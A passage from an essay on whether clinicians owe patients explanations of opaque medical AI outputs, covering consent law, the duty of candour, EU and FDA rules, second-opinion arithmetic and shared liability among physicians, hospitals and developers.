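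The leading British case on consent, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), also supports this view. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and was expecting a large baby. Her obstetrician did not tell her about the 9 to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders would become stuck during a vaginal birth. They did become stuck, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it.

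Ibrahim and Hudson cite *Montgomery* for its emphasis on intelligible explanation, though they acknowledge that the case did not concern AI. Under its test, Mary should hear about the side effects, the alternatives and the chances of success. She should probably also hear that the ranking comes from software and how often it is wrong, since many patients would consider both significant. But the court was concerned with risks and alternatives, and it did not require the obstetrician to explain how researchers had arrived at the figure of 9 to 10%.

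Mary's question is still fair, and it could mean several things. She might be asking what goal the system was designed for. Amann and colleagues note that a system designed to maximise survival may not suit a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering. The developers can say what they designed the system to predict, even if they cannot explain its ranking for Mary.

Mary might instead be asking whether surgery causes the better results. If the system learned from hospital records, the women who had surgery may have been healthier to begin with, much as the asthmatic patients had received better care. Bjerring and Busch avoid this problem by assuming that the system is reliable, but a real doctor could not assume that. Mary would need evidence from a trial or a careful comparison of similar patients, because a list of the features that the model weighted would not show whether surgery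 caused the difference.

Or she might want to know which facts about her make the other treatments look so poor. Suppose the ranking depends on a family history of ovarian cancer that someone entered in her record by mistake. Mary is the person most likely to notice the error, but only if someone tells her that this history affected the ranking. The chance to catch such errors is the best reason to explain an individual output to a patient. Checking her whole record with her would also reveal the mistake, but that is hardly practical with hundreds of variables.

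Gerdes discusses a related proposal by Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who want patients to have a right to contest AI diagnoses. Patients would receive information about the data, the risk of bias, the system's accuracy and its role in the decision. Gerdes thinks this information suits hospital managers and technical experts better than patients. Even a patient who understands data science may be unable to judge whether a clinical dataset was prepared properly, and she would have to take in the information along with the news of her illness.

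An explanation can also mislead, as the theory behind the older, more extensive breast operations did. Mary would be better off with an unexplained ranking supported by good trials than with a convincing theory without that support.

Bjerring and Busch reply that doctors can tell patients more about a drug whose workings nobody knows than about an opaque system's recommendation. They can still describe how researchers tested the drug and the age, sex and ethnicity of the people in the trials. A neural network might rely on a mixture of education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy, which would mean nothing to anyone. But this is also a problem for the Explanation View, because Mary would then learn nothing useful from even a perfectly accurate explanation. Bjerring and Busch do not claim that explanations would solve the problem, and they leave open whether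 medicine should restrict opaque systems, hope for transparent ones or relax its ideals.

They also concede that Mary and her doctor can look for another treatment if the recommended one conflicts with her values. So the system doesn't take the choice away from her. The doctor can present the ranking as advice with a known success rate, tell her that nobody can explain it, and help her decide how much weight to give it.

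Patients' wishes don't settle whether they are owed the model's reasons. Gerdes cites a Danish survey in which people's first priority was that a physician remain responsible for treatment, followed by explainability and then by testing for discrimination. Blackman and Veerapen cite research in which the public trusted accurate systems more than understandable ones. People may reasonably want both accuracy and explainability, and neither finding establishes which a doctor should choose when she can offer only one.

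### Candour after harm

The third argument concerns patients like the woman with sepsis. In England, healthcare providers have a statutory duty of candour under Regulation 20. Ibrahim and Hudson write that after a serious safety incident, the provider must apologise and tell the patient the known facts about what happened. They argue that using opaque systems in high-risk care is presumptively wrong if the hospital could foresee that clinicians would be unable to explain a harmful decision.

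Ibrahim and Hudson do not ask clinicians to explain the mathematics of a neural network. They require three things of a meaningful explanation:

1. the main clinical features that drove the output, such as vital signs or blood results;
2. the logic that connects them to the output, in medical terms;
3. the model's known limits or error rates for patients with that presentation.

For the woman in the emergency department, the first might be her normal pulse, and the second might be that the model treats a normal pulse as evidence against sepsis. The third might be that the model misses more sepsis cases among patients on beta-blockers. The third would probably have been the most useful to the physician on duty, but it is a validation result, so a supporter of the Validation View could ask for it too.

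Ibrahim and Hudson base the amount of explanation they demand on how severe the possible harm is, whether staff can reverse the decision, how much freedom the clinician keeps and how vulnerable the patients are. A model that predicts missed appointments needs almost no explanation, because the worst result is a wasted slot or an unnecessary text message. Tools that monitor chronic disease need a partial explanation, such as a list of the features that contributed most. Systems for emergency triage, critical care or acute diagnosis need clear medical reasoning and records that let investigators reconstruct an individual case.

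Gerdes also thinks that the demand should depend on the stakes, and gives an example from Bispebjerg and Frederiksberg hospital in Copenhagen. An algorithm there examines images of patients whose general practitioners have referred them for a knee MRI. If it finds no osteoarthritis, the patient has the scan straight away. If it finds some, the patient has further consultations instead, because Danish guidelines do not recommend a scan. Gerdes argues that neither the radiologist nor the patient needs an explanation of the individual result. The radiologist does need to know how developers trained and tested the algorithm, and that it ignores exceptions like a broken leg, which calls for a scan even in a patient with osteoarthritis. This is general knowledge about the algorithm, like knowing that a sepsis model relies on heart rate.

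Scaling the demand by risk is sensible, but it creates a difficulty for Ibrahim and Hudson. For moderate-risk tools, they accept feature lists from two common explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, but they warn that these methods can be unstable or unfaithful to the model. High-risk systems therefore need something better, and Ibrahim and Hudson do not specify what would count. If a vendor keeps a simple model secret, disclosing it might be enough. For a large neural network, the hospital may have to choose between a simpler model and no model. If the simpler model missed more cases of sepsis, some patients would die so that others could have explanations they might need later. Ibrahim and Hudson recognise this objection and reply that medicine also depends on accountability, autonomy and trust, but they do not say how much accuracy to give up for them.

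The appeal to candour has a further problem. If the duty is to give an honest account of the known facts, a hospital can meet it without knowing why the model produced the score. Staff could tell the woman's family that the system rated her risk as low, that they delayed a senior review because of this, that her beta-blocker had probably hidden a warning sign, and that the vendor refuses to say more. This would be painful to say but candid. Ibrahim and Hudson themselves say that candour does not require certainty. The stronger duty, to explain how staff reached the decision, is an ethical one they add to the legal duty.

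That ethical duty is still plausible. Someone who could not have known the reasons for a decision has a better excuse for not giving them than someone who agreed in advance not to find out. If a hospital's contract for a triage system let the vendor withhold all information after a patient's death, the family could reasonably complain about that contract. They would have more of a complaint against the hospital and the vendor than against the physician, who probably never saw the contract.

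### Is human reasoning any more open?

Critics of the Explanation View often reply that doctors are black boxes too, since even experienced physicians partly reconstruct their reasoning after making a decision. If medicine should avoid decisions that nobody can explain, it should also avoid many that doctors make. Adams takes this objection seriously because it would be absurd for a principle to condemn much of ordinary medicine, and applying the principle only to AI might be a double standard.

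Adams answers that other people can often find the reasons for a physician's decision even when the physician cannot. Physicians absorb social norms as they train, and these norms shape decisions that feel like intuition. An investigator can study the training, the department's habits and the rules that staff follow. Someone investigating the delay in the sepsis case might learn that the department taught its staff to let the score determine the queue.

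This is a good answer to the claim that human decisions are wholly opaque, but it gives only general explanations. A department's habits may explain why its doctors tend to trust low scores, but not why this doctor discounted this woman's confusion. Such an explanation is closer to what Amann and colleagues call a first-level explanation, and investigators can often find a similar one for a model by studying its training data and inputs.

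In one respect a model is easier to investigate than a physician. Investigators can't rerun a physician's decision with one fact changed, but with a working copy of the software they can enter the woman's data again with a pulse of 115 and see whether the score rises. Such a test requires the vendor's cooperation and the version that was running at the time, but not the model's weights. Blackman and Veerapen likewise note that researchers can study how an opaque model's outputs vary with its inputs. Ibrahim and Hudson's claim that structural opacity rules out a meaningful explanation is therefore too strong, at least for the first of their three requirements.

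The physician can say whether he examined her, whether he noticed the confusion and what he took it to mean, and the family can challenge him. No such experiment replaces this, and even a perfect explanation of the score would not answer these questions.

Gerdes appears to have moved somewhat closer to the Validation View since 2024, arguing in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation can supply part of the explainability that patients and physicians need to act autonomously.

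### What European law grants

Patients in the European Union have two legal rights to an explanation, and neither fits clinical decisions very well. The older one comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) lets people subject to such decisions ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Scholars disagreed about whether this included the reasons for an individual decision. Blackman and Veerapen report that sceptics argued that the right to an explanation appears only in recital 71, in the regulation's non-binding preamble.

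The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this dispute in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result. Supplying a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Under this ruling, a flat refusal like the one in the sepsis case would be hard to sustain.

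The right depends on the word "solely". If a physician considers an output and then decides for herself, Article 22 normally does not apply, but it can apply when the human contributes little to the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it. A hospital that ranks patients by their scores, with nobody reviewing the ranking, might be in a similar position.

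The second right comes from *Article 86* of the AI Act (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk) and can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It covers a decision that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems, if the decision significantly affects someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

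Article 86 applies only to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. Annex III covers sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Most diagnostic and treatment software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device under the product laws listed in Annex I, and Article 86 does not cover software that is high-risk for that reason alone. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, adds that the right to an explanation matters only where the GDPR does not already provide one.

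In an EU hospital, the woman with sepsis could probably invoke Article 86, because a triage system influenced how long she waited. Mary probably could not, although her case involves shared decision-making, where Holm thinks explanations are required. She would have to rely on informed consent law. Blackman and Veerapen quote three scholars who argue that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights in effect requires explainable AI, because it requires free and informed consent in medicine. Blackman and Veerapen themselves conclude that the Charter rules out only opaque systems that decide autonomously.

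Even the woman with sepsis might learn little. The hospital could say that her low score placed her behind other patients and that no senior doctor reviewed the order. This would describe the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but it would not explain why the model discounted her confusion.

Her right may also not be enforceable yet. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Service Desk's text marks no change to Article 86, so a patient could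 argue that it already applies. A hospital could answer that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect, and a court would have to decide.

Clinicians may gain more from Article 13 of the Act, which Gerdes cites. It requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This could mean disclosing error rates, known limits and the most important inputs, but it does not guarantee an explanation of every output.

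## The view that the physician's own judgment must carry the decision

A physician who knows a model's error rates and main inputs still has to decide what its output means for a particular patient. On the own-judgment view, the output can be one piece of evidence, but the decision must rest on grounds she has assessed herself. She can use validation results to decide how much weight to give the output, and an explanation may help her notice a mistake, but she must still give her own account of the findings, the alternatives and the patient's wishes.

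Some doctors already describe their work with AI in this way. For *AI in medical diagnosis*, Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024) interviewed 17 dermatologists about diagnosing melanoma and concluded that software can supply a prediction while the doctor makes the judgment. The interviews are weak evidence of what doctors generally think, since 11 of the 17 worked at a clinic where Göndöcs was operational director.

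### Triangulation

McCradden and Stedman (2024), an AI ethicist and a lawyer, defend the view in *Explaining decisions without explainability*. They reject the demand for an explanation of each output because no current post-hoc method has been shown to reveal how a model reached its prediction for a particular patient. They also worry that the demand shifts attention from the patient to the tool.

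They rely instead on the legal idea of a reasonable decision, one a clinician makes using all the evidence available to her and considering the patient's situation. Such a decision can still turn out badly. Because every tool is sometimes wrong, they want clinicians to triangulate by comparing several sources of evidence and asking what the tool's output adds to the rest.

In one of their examples, a tool predicts whether patients are likely to return to hospital within 48 hours of discharge, and gives two patients the same prediction. Patient A lives in the city centre, has private insurance and could easily return. Patient B lives in a rural area, is underinsured and tends not to seek care. A wrong prediction would be more dangerous for B, so a physician could reasonably discharge A and keep B in hospital. She can justify this from what she knows about the patients, without any explanation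 of the prediction.

The example supports triangulation more strongly than McCradden and Stedman claim. If the developers trained the tool on readmissions, a patient who fell ill at home and stayed there would have counted as a successful discharge. The tool might then rate patients like B as ready to leave partly because they rarely return to the hospital. A physician could suspect this just from knowing what the tool predicts.

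Their other example is a physician who types a patient's symptoms into ChatGPT. McCradden and Stedman think accepting the answer as the diagnosis would be as unreasonable as adopting a random search result. They suggest she ask whether a physician in her position would find the decision reasonable without ChatGPT, what other evidence supports it, and how its possible harms compare with those of the alternatives.

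Asking what would be reasonable without ChatGPT is too strict if it rules out every idea the software prompted. Suppose ChatGPT names a rare infection the physician had not considered, and she realises that it would explain the patient's rash and is consistent with a recent trip abroad. She thought of the infection because of ChatGPT, but the rash and the trip justify testing for it, so she can defend the test without citing the software's reasoning.

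Triangulation is less useful when the sources are not independent. A physician's judgment and a sepsis score may both depend on the same vital signs, for example, so a beta-blocker that slows the patient's heart rate can make both wrong.

### The model as a second opinion

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, ask whether AI could replace the doctor who gives a second opinion. Patients sometimes request such opinions, physicians seek them informally from colleagues, and some programmes, such as German breast cancer screening, require them. Kempt and Nagel treat the two doctors as epistemic peers, meaning equally well placed to judge the question. If a peer looks at the same evidence and reaches a different diagnosis, the physician should become less confident in her own. The two can then exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they agree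 they need more evidence.

A physician can't settle a disagreement with a diagnostic model by exchanging reasons, because the model provides none she could challenge and does not respond to hers. Kempt and Nagel doubt that post-hoc explanations will change this, since a physician shown a list of influential features must still interpret them as reasons herself. She must therefore either adopt a diagnosis she can't confirm or reject an accurate system without being able to say where it went wrong. They compare her to a doctor whose colleague gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before he can defend it. They don't think the doctor should simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, however good his record was.

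Kempt and Nagel wrote before language-model assistants could reply fluently to a physician's objections. The physician can check the arguments in such a reply, but they may not reflect how the assistant actually reached its recommendation, so the exchange is less like one between colleagues than it appears.

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". The physician makes her own diagnosis before she consults the system. If the system's diagnosis matches hers, she can go ahead. If they conflict, another physician must give an opinion, so that people settle the matter and remain responsible for it. The rule gives up some of the speed that makes AI attractive. It also assumes that doctors are available, and they accept that where there are none, the need for care outweighs their concerns about responsibility.

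In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel discuss the danger that physicians will look at the system's answer first and fit their own diagnosis to it. One remedy they suggest is software that reacts only to a diagnosis the physician has already made.

In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand question the assumption that a physician has less to justify when the system agrees with her. Whether they are right depends on how informative the agreement is, which a simple calculation can show.

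### What agreement and disagreement are worth

Suppose a physician and a model answer a yes-or-no question about each of 100 patients, such as whether a mole is a melanoma. The physician is right about 80 patients and the model about 90. Their errors are independent, so the physician is just as likely to be wrong when the model is right as when it is wrong.

The model and the physician then agree about 74 patients, and they are right about 72 of these, or 97%, and wrong about 2. They disagree about the other 26, where the model is right about 18, or 69%, and the physician about 8.

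Agreement is therefore valuable even if nobody can explain the model's answer. A physician who is right 80% of the time on her own can be 97% confident in her diagnosis after an independent model that is right 90% of the time confirms it. But if she merely copies the model, they agree about all 100 patients and are right about 90, so their agreement is no better evidence than the model's answer alone.

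In practice, the physician's errors and the model's are rarely independent. A blurred photograph can mislead both, and a model trained on doctors' diagnoses may have learned their mistakes. The table below keeps the physician's accuracy at 80% and the model's at 90%, except in the last row, where the physician gives the model's answers.

| How the errors are related | They agree | Right when they agree | Model right when they disagree |
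|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (both wrong about 2 patients in 100) | 74% | 97% | 69% |
| Partly shared (both wrong about 6 in 100) | 82% | 93% | 78% |
| Physician wrong whenever the model is wrong | 90% | 89% | 100% |
| Physician copies the model | 100% | 90% | They never disagree |

As a physician's errors overlap more with the model's, their agreement becomes weaker evidence that they are right, and the model is more often right when they disagree. A physician who makes all of the model's mistakes and some of her own can't improve on its accuracy. To judge how far to trust agreement, she needs to know how often she and the model are wrong about the same patients, which a hospital can't learn from their separate accuracy figures.

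The averages also combine positive and negative diagnoses, which can differ in reliability. Suppose that 5 in 100 patients have the disease, that errors are independent, and that the physician and the model are each as accurate with sick patients as with healthy ones. When the two agree, a negative diagnosis is almost certainly right, but a positive one is right only about 65% of the time, because most patients are healthy and even a low rate of shared false positives adds up. This supports Jongsma and Sand's doubt, since a physician about to remove an organ because both diagnoses were positive would still have a lot to justify.

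If the model predicts disease and the physician disagrees, the chance of disease is about 11%. *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, a project page from TORCH, an Oxford humanities centre, describes a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the gut. The physician suspects the gut and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the hospital's system flags a probable cardiac event and advises immediate admission. If the chance of a cardiac event were 11%, the physician would probably be right about the gut, but she should still order heart tests because a missed cardiac event is much worse than an unnecessary test. She can make that decision without first settling whether she or the system is right.

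The same arithmetic can test Kempt and Nagel's rule. Suppose that a second physician, also right 80% of the time and independently of the first physician and the model, decides the 26 disputed cases. She gets about 21 of them right, which brings the total to 93 in 100. This is better than following the model every time, so a rule meant to protect responsibility also improves accuracy. But the rule requires an extra consultation for about a quarter of patients, and doctors who trained together may make the same mistakes. If the second physician got fewer than 18 of the 26 right, patients would do better if staff always followed the model.

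### The FDA's test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the idea of independent judgment to decide which software it regulates. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some CDS software is not a medical device. To escape that category, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
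3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

An image classifier fails the first criterion, however well its makers explain it. For other software, much depends on the fourth. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued in January, recommends that the maker state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for. The maker should also provide, in plain language:

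- the inputs the software needs, how staff should obtain them, why they matter and what quality of data it requires;
- the general method and the development data, so that the professional can judge whether the patients resemble her own and whether the developers used separate data for validation;
- the results of validation studies, including any groups of patients in whom performance is untested or highly variable;
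- for each patient, any missing, corrupted or unexpected values that bear on the recommendation.

The FDA wants this background whether or not the software is complex or proprietary, though makers may meet the criterion in other ways. Most of it concerns the model in general, and a supporter of the Validation View would ask for much the same information. But the notice about missing values concerns one patient. A physician who learns that a low risk score was calculated without a blood count has a specific reason to distrust it, even if she can't follow the calculation.

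The agency's examples require more than its list does. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces one about software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and the physician has time to think. It still fails, because she cannot see which information it takes from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. That last requirement comes close to the Explanation View, and makers of complex neural networks may find it hard to meet. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, see signs that the FDA now expects less detail than it did in 2022, since a general summary suited to the user may be enough. The law firm Covington notes that the guidance never addresses AI directly.

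Software for urgent decisions can't pass at all. The FDA reasons that a professional who has to act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. A program that searches records for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device. The agency is lenient toward predictions of future heart trouble, but not toward predictions for the next 24 hours. It does not say where between the two a decision becomes time-critical.

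The main change in 2026 concerns software that offers a single recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated such software as a device and expected a list of options instead. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, a single recommendation still fails the third criterion, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software might, for example, recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Covington notes that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate". The change removes a small aid to independent judgment, because a physician who is not shown a list has to think of the alternatives herself.

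These criteria determine what a product's maker must do, not what a physician must do, and the guidance does not legally bind even the makers. A physician may use a sepsis alarm that fails the test. She may have better evidence for it than for software that passes, because the FDA can require a device's maker to seek clearance before selling it. Software that passes can reach her without that review, on the assumption that she will do the checking. The statutory test depends on what the maker intends the software to enable, and it does not require her to read any of the information.

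### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals more with the people who use a system, though it too mainly binds developers. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system, including hospitals, to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties along with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

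Article 14 would give a physician the power to overrule a model, but it doesn't specify when she would be right to do so or require her to reach her own diagnosis first. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it. No similar rule protects patients. Kempt and Nagel would call in another doctor, but only after a disagreement.

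The two legal systems also treat urgent decisions differently. The FDA assumes that hurried staff can't review a recommendation properly, so it regulates the software as a device. The EU requires developers to make human oversight effective even in emergency triage. Better design can show a doctor the important facts faster, but it can't give her more time to examine the patient.

### Does overriding an accurate model harm patients?

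The main objection to the own-judgment view is that it can harm patients. If the model is right about 90 patients in 100 and the physician about 80, insisting on her own answer in every case means ten more wrong diagnoses, and a patient whose cancer goes untreated is no better off because a human made the mistake. When the two disagree and she has no other information, she is more likely than the model to be wrong. Bjerring and Busch use this kind of reasoning to argue that physicians have a duty to follow a superior system.

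Kempt and Nagel answer that a model's success rate doesn't excuse the physician from making a diagnosis, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for errors. This reply is weak, because a physician who decides to follow a well-tested model can answer for that decision, just as she can for prescribing a well-tested drug. It would also be strange to accept ten extra wrong diagnoses to make it easier to assign blame.

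The stronger reply is that a physician sometimes has information about a patient that the model lacks. Suppose that for 10 of the 100 patients, the model never receives an important fact, such as a drug the patient buys without a prescription. For these 10, the model is right half the time and the physician 90% of the time. If the model is still right for 90% of all the patients and the physician for 80%, then among the other 90 patients the model is right roughly 94% of the time and the physician 79%.

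If errors within each group are independent, the physician is right in 90% of disagreements about the patients with a hidden fact, and the model is right in 82% of disagreements about the others. She should therefore rely on her own judgment for the ten patients with a hidden fact and on the model for the rest. She will then decide correctly for 94 patients in 100, which is better than either could do alone.

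This gain depends on her recognising the right patients. If she also overrides the model for about 26 of the other 90, chosen no better than at random, she loses the whole benefit. A general feeling that a patient is unusual is therefore a poor reason to override an accurate model. She should be able to name the fact that makes the patient unusual, give some reason to think the model did not account for it, and explain why it changes the answer. Trials that compare physicians, models and the two together can show how often real doctors manage this.

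Physicians may also have less of this private knowledge as developers connect models to more of the record. A model with access to the nurses' notes may have the information about the drug as soon as the physician does. It will still lack whatever nobody has written down, such as how ill the patient looks or what her daughter said in the corridor.

The reply that appeals to the patient's values has a narrower scope, because it applies to treatment choices but not to diagnoses. A patient's fear of surgery is no reason to think that her tumour is benign, so the physician can't cite it against a model's diagnosis. But a physician who departs from a model's treatment ranking because the patient wants something else isn't claiming to be more accurate than the model, so the accuracy objection doesn't apply.

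The model's accuracy alone also does not determine how much patients benefit. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that the benefit depends on how physicians and patients interpret the outputs, so choosing the most accurate opaque system over a slightly less accurate one that people understand could do harm. That is possible, but a hospital would have to measure how well its staff perform with each system before choosing the less accurate one.

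The own-judgment view is most defensible if it allows a physician to judge that she should defer to the model. She might justify ordering a biopsy by saying that, although she examined the mole and thought it harmless, the model has a better record than hers on patients like this one and she knew of nothing it had missed. She has assessed these grounds herself, even though she can't explain the model's answer. The view still requires her to consider whether the answer suits the patient before she accepts it.

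The physician on duty in the sepsis case could defend himself in a similar way if he had examined the woman. He would have to say how he interpreted her confusion and whether he noticed the beta-blocker, and he might have to admit that he gave them too little weight. If he had not yet seen her, he had no judgment of his own to defend. The hospital had decided that the score should set patients' places in the queue, and it had set hers before any senior doctor formed an opinion.

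## The view that hospitals and developers owe part of the justification

On the shared-responsibility view, the physician on duty in the sepsis case cannot justify the delay alone. He can answer for what he saw and did, but the hospital and the vendor owe the family the rest of the justification, because the hospital let a score determine the order of patients in the queue and the vendor kept the score's calculation secret.

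A good defence of relying on a model includes facts about the model, such as how often it misses sepsis in the hospital that uses it. Most physicians had no part in choosing the model and cannot find out these facts. It is unreasonable to demand reasons from someone who cannot get them, so the hospital that bought the model and the developer that built it must supply them.

### What the hospital knows and the physician doesn't

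Theunissen and Browning (2022) call this kind of account an institutional explanation. It gives clinicians the reasons for relying on a particular tool, in their own hospital, for a particular purpose. After the woman's collapse, a full account would have to cover questions like these:

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did the hospital buy this tool? | Hospital |
| What does the score measure, and what patients did the developer train it on? | Developer |
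| How often does it miss sepsis in this department? | Hospital, with the developer's help |
| Why does a low score allow a senior review to wait? | Hospital |
| Who checks whether its accuracy has fallen? | Hospital or developer, depending on the contract |
| Did anyone examine the woman, and what did they make of her confusion? | Physician |

The third question matters because a vendor's figures may not hold locally, as the tests of the Epic models showed. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter for leaders of academic medical centres, cites a more successful sepsis platform at the Cleveland Clinic. Across more than 760,000 patient encounters, it identified 46% more sepsis cases than older tools and produced a tenth as many false alerts. These figures come from the clinic itself and do not show whether more patients survived. According to the chapter, the results depended on rigorous local validation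 and continued monitoring, but hospitals more often rely on the vendor's figures when they deploy a tool and discover problems later. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* reports that relatively few organisations have well-developed policies for governing AI or vetting vendors.

A physician can reasonably take the hospital's word for such facts, just as a surgeon trusts that the instruments are sterile without testing them herself. But the hospital has to tell the physician, because a validation report in a committee's files gives her no reason to trust a score if she has never heard of the report. If the hospital tells her that it tested the tool when it did not, she has a good excuse for relying on the tool, but her decision is no better supported than before. The shared-responsibility view therefore concerns both blame and evidence, and a hospital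 cannot supply the evidence she needed for her decision by accepting all the blame after an accident.

The argument is weaker when the physician chose the tool. If she signs up for a language-model assistant on her own, no hospital has vetted it for her, and no one has required her to use it. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 85% of physicians wanted to be consulted or directly involved in decisions about adopting AI. If they are, they will also have to answer for some of those decisions.

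### Oversight on the hospital's terms

A hospital also controls how much time physicians have to check what a model produces. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that introduces a fast and accurate system for detecting sepsis or planning cancer treatment. The clinic tells its physicians to review the system's suggestions instead of making full assessments themselves. Because reviewing takes less time, the clinic also assigns each physician more patients. Most physicians would probably accept whatever the system suggested.

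Formally, a human still makes every decision in this clinic. Giorgetti and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for a machine's mistakes and so shields its makers. They add that this person may also shield the hospital, since the hospital designed the work. They want physicians to have the training and time to evaluate outputs. They doubt that explanations would solve the problem, because physicians cannot always use explanations well.

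This is a strong argument against holding the physician solely responsible, but it doesn't excuse everything she does under such conditions. If she knows that the two minutes she has for each patient are too few, she can tell the clinic. Whether she can do more than complain depends on how easily she could refuse the work.

A new California law requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). The bodies that oversee physicians have focused more on the individual physician. Law360 quotes Ehrenfeld, speaking for the AMA, objecting that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the physician solely liable for harm. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Law360 that the emphasis on physicians surprised him, and suggested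 that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly.

### When the tool changes

Even a good institutional explanation can go out of date, because developers keep updating their models. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases where a new version of a model gives a different output from the old one on the same data, and expert users cannot tell why. Hatherley calls this update opacity. It matters because physicians learn from experience when to trust a tool, and what they learned may not apply to the updated version.

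Suppose a triage tool's approval allows it to miss up to 10% of urgent patients. It misses 6%, whether or not they take beta-blockers. The developer retrains it, and it now misses 5% of the urgent patients who don't take these drugs and 25% of those who do. If one urgent patient in ten takes them, the overall figure rises only to 7%, which is still within the limit. Four days later a registrar, a doctor training as a specialist, sees a low urgency score for a patient on a beta-blocker. She has watched the tool handle such patients well for months, and nobody has told her that it has changed.

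The EU AI Act would not necessarily help her. As Ferrario and Hatherley explain, the developer of a high-risk system needs a new assessment if it changes the system's intended purpose, or makes an unplanned change that affects compliance with the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the developer specified and documented in advance do not require a new assessment. So a lawful update can still change what a low score means for some patients.

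Ferrario and Hatherley propose that developers list the qualities that matter in a system, such as accuracy, robustness and security, and decide how to measure each. A function then assigns the measurements to one of a few levels. In their toy example, which uses accuracy alone, a system stays at the top level while its accuracy is above 0.9, and below that it no longer meets the agreed requirements. Separate thresholds apply to smaller changes within a level. When a change is large enough to affect how people should use the system, the developer or hospital must tell the users concerned. Ferrario and Hatherley reject the two simplest remedies, announcing every change and ending updates, because clinicians would soon stop reading the announcements and models that weren't updated would gradually fit current patients less well.

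The proposal would help the registrar only if someone had measured missed cases among patients on beta-blockers. A rise in the overall figure from 6% to 7% might not reach the threshold set for it. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method determines which measures and thresholds to use, and that a clinician in acute care may have no realistic chance to read an update notice. But their analysis strengthens the case for shared responsibility, because the registrar could have studied the tool carefully when the hospital introduced it and still been wrong about it that night. Unless the hospital keeps a record of the version in use, she may not be able to show afterwards that the tool had changed.

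### What the AMA wants

Professional bodies have turned the idea of shared responsibility into proposals about who should pay when patients are harmed. Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the AMA published a liability framework on 29 October 2026. The AMA presents it as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation.

The framework assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises the reasoning that physicians should not have to keep AI from harming patients when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, notes that the AMA also targets vendors' indemnification clauses,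 which can make a customer cover the cost of a lawsuit against the vendor.

Two weeks earlier, the AMA had issued a separate, nonbinding framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical tasks with some independence. According to a summary co-written by Kallur, it recommends that health care providers decide who is accountable by looking at how much authority and control each party had, what it knew about the risks, and whether it could have prevented the harm or made it less severe.

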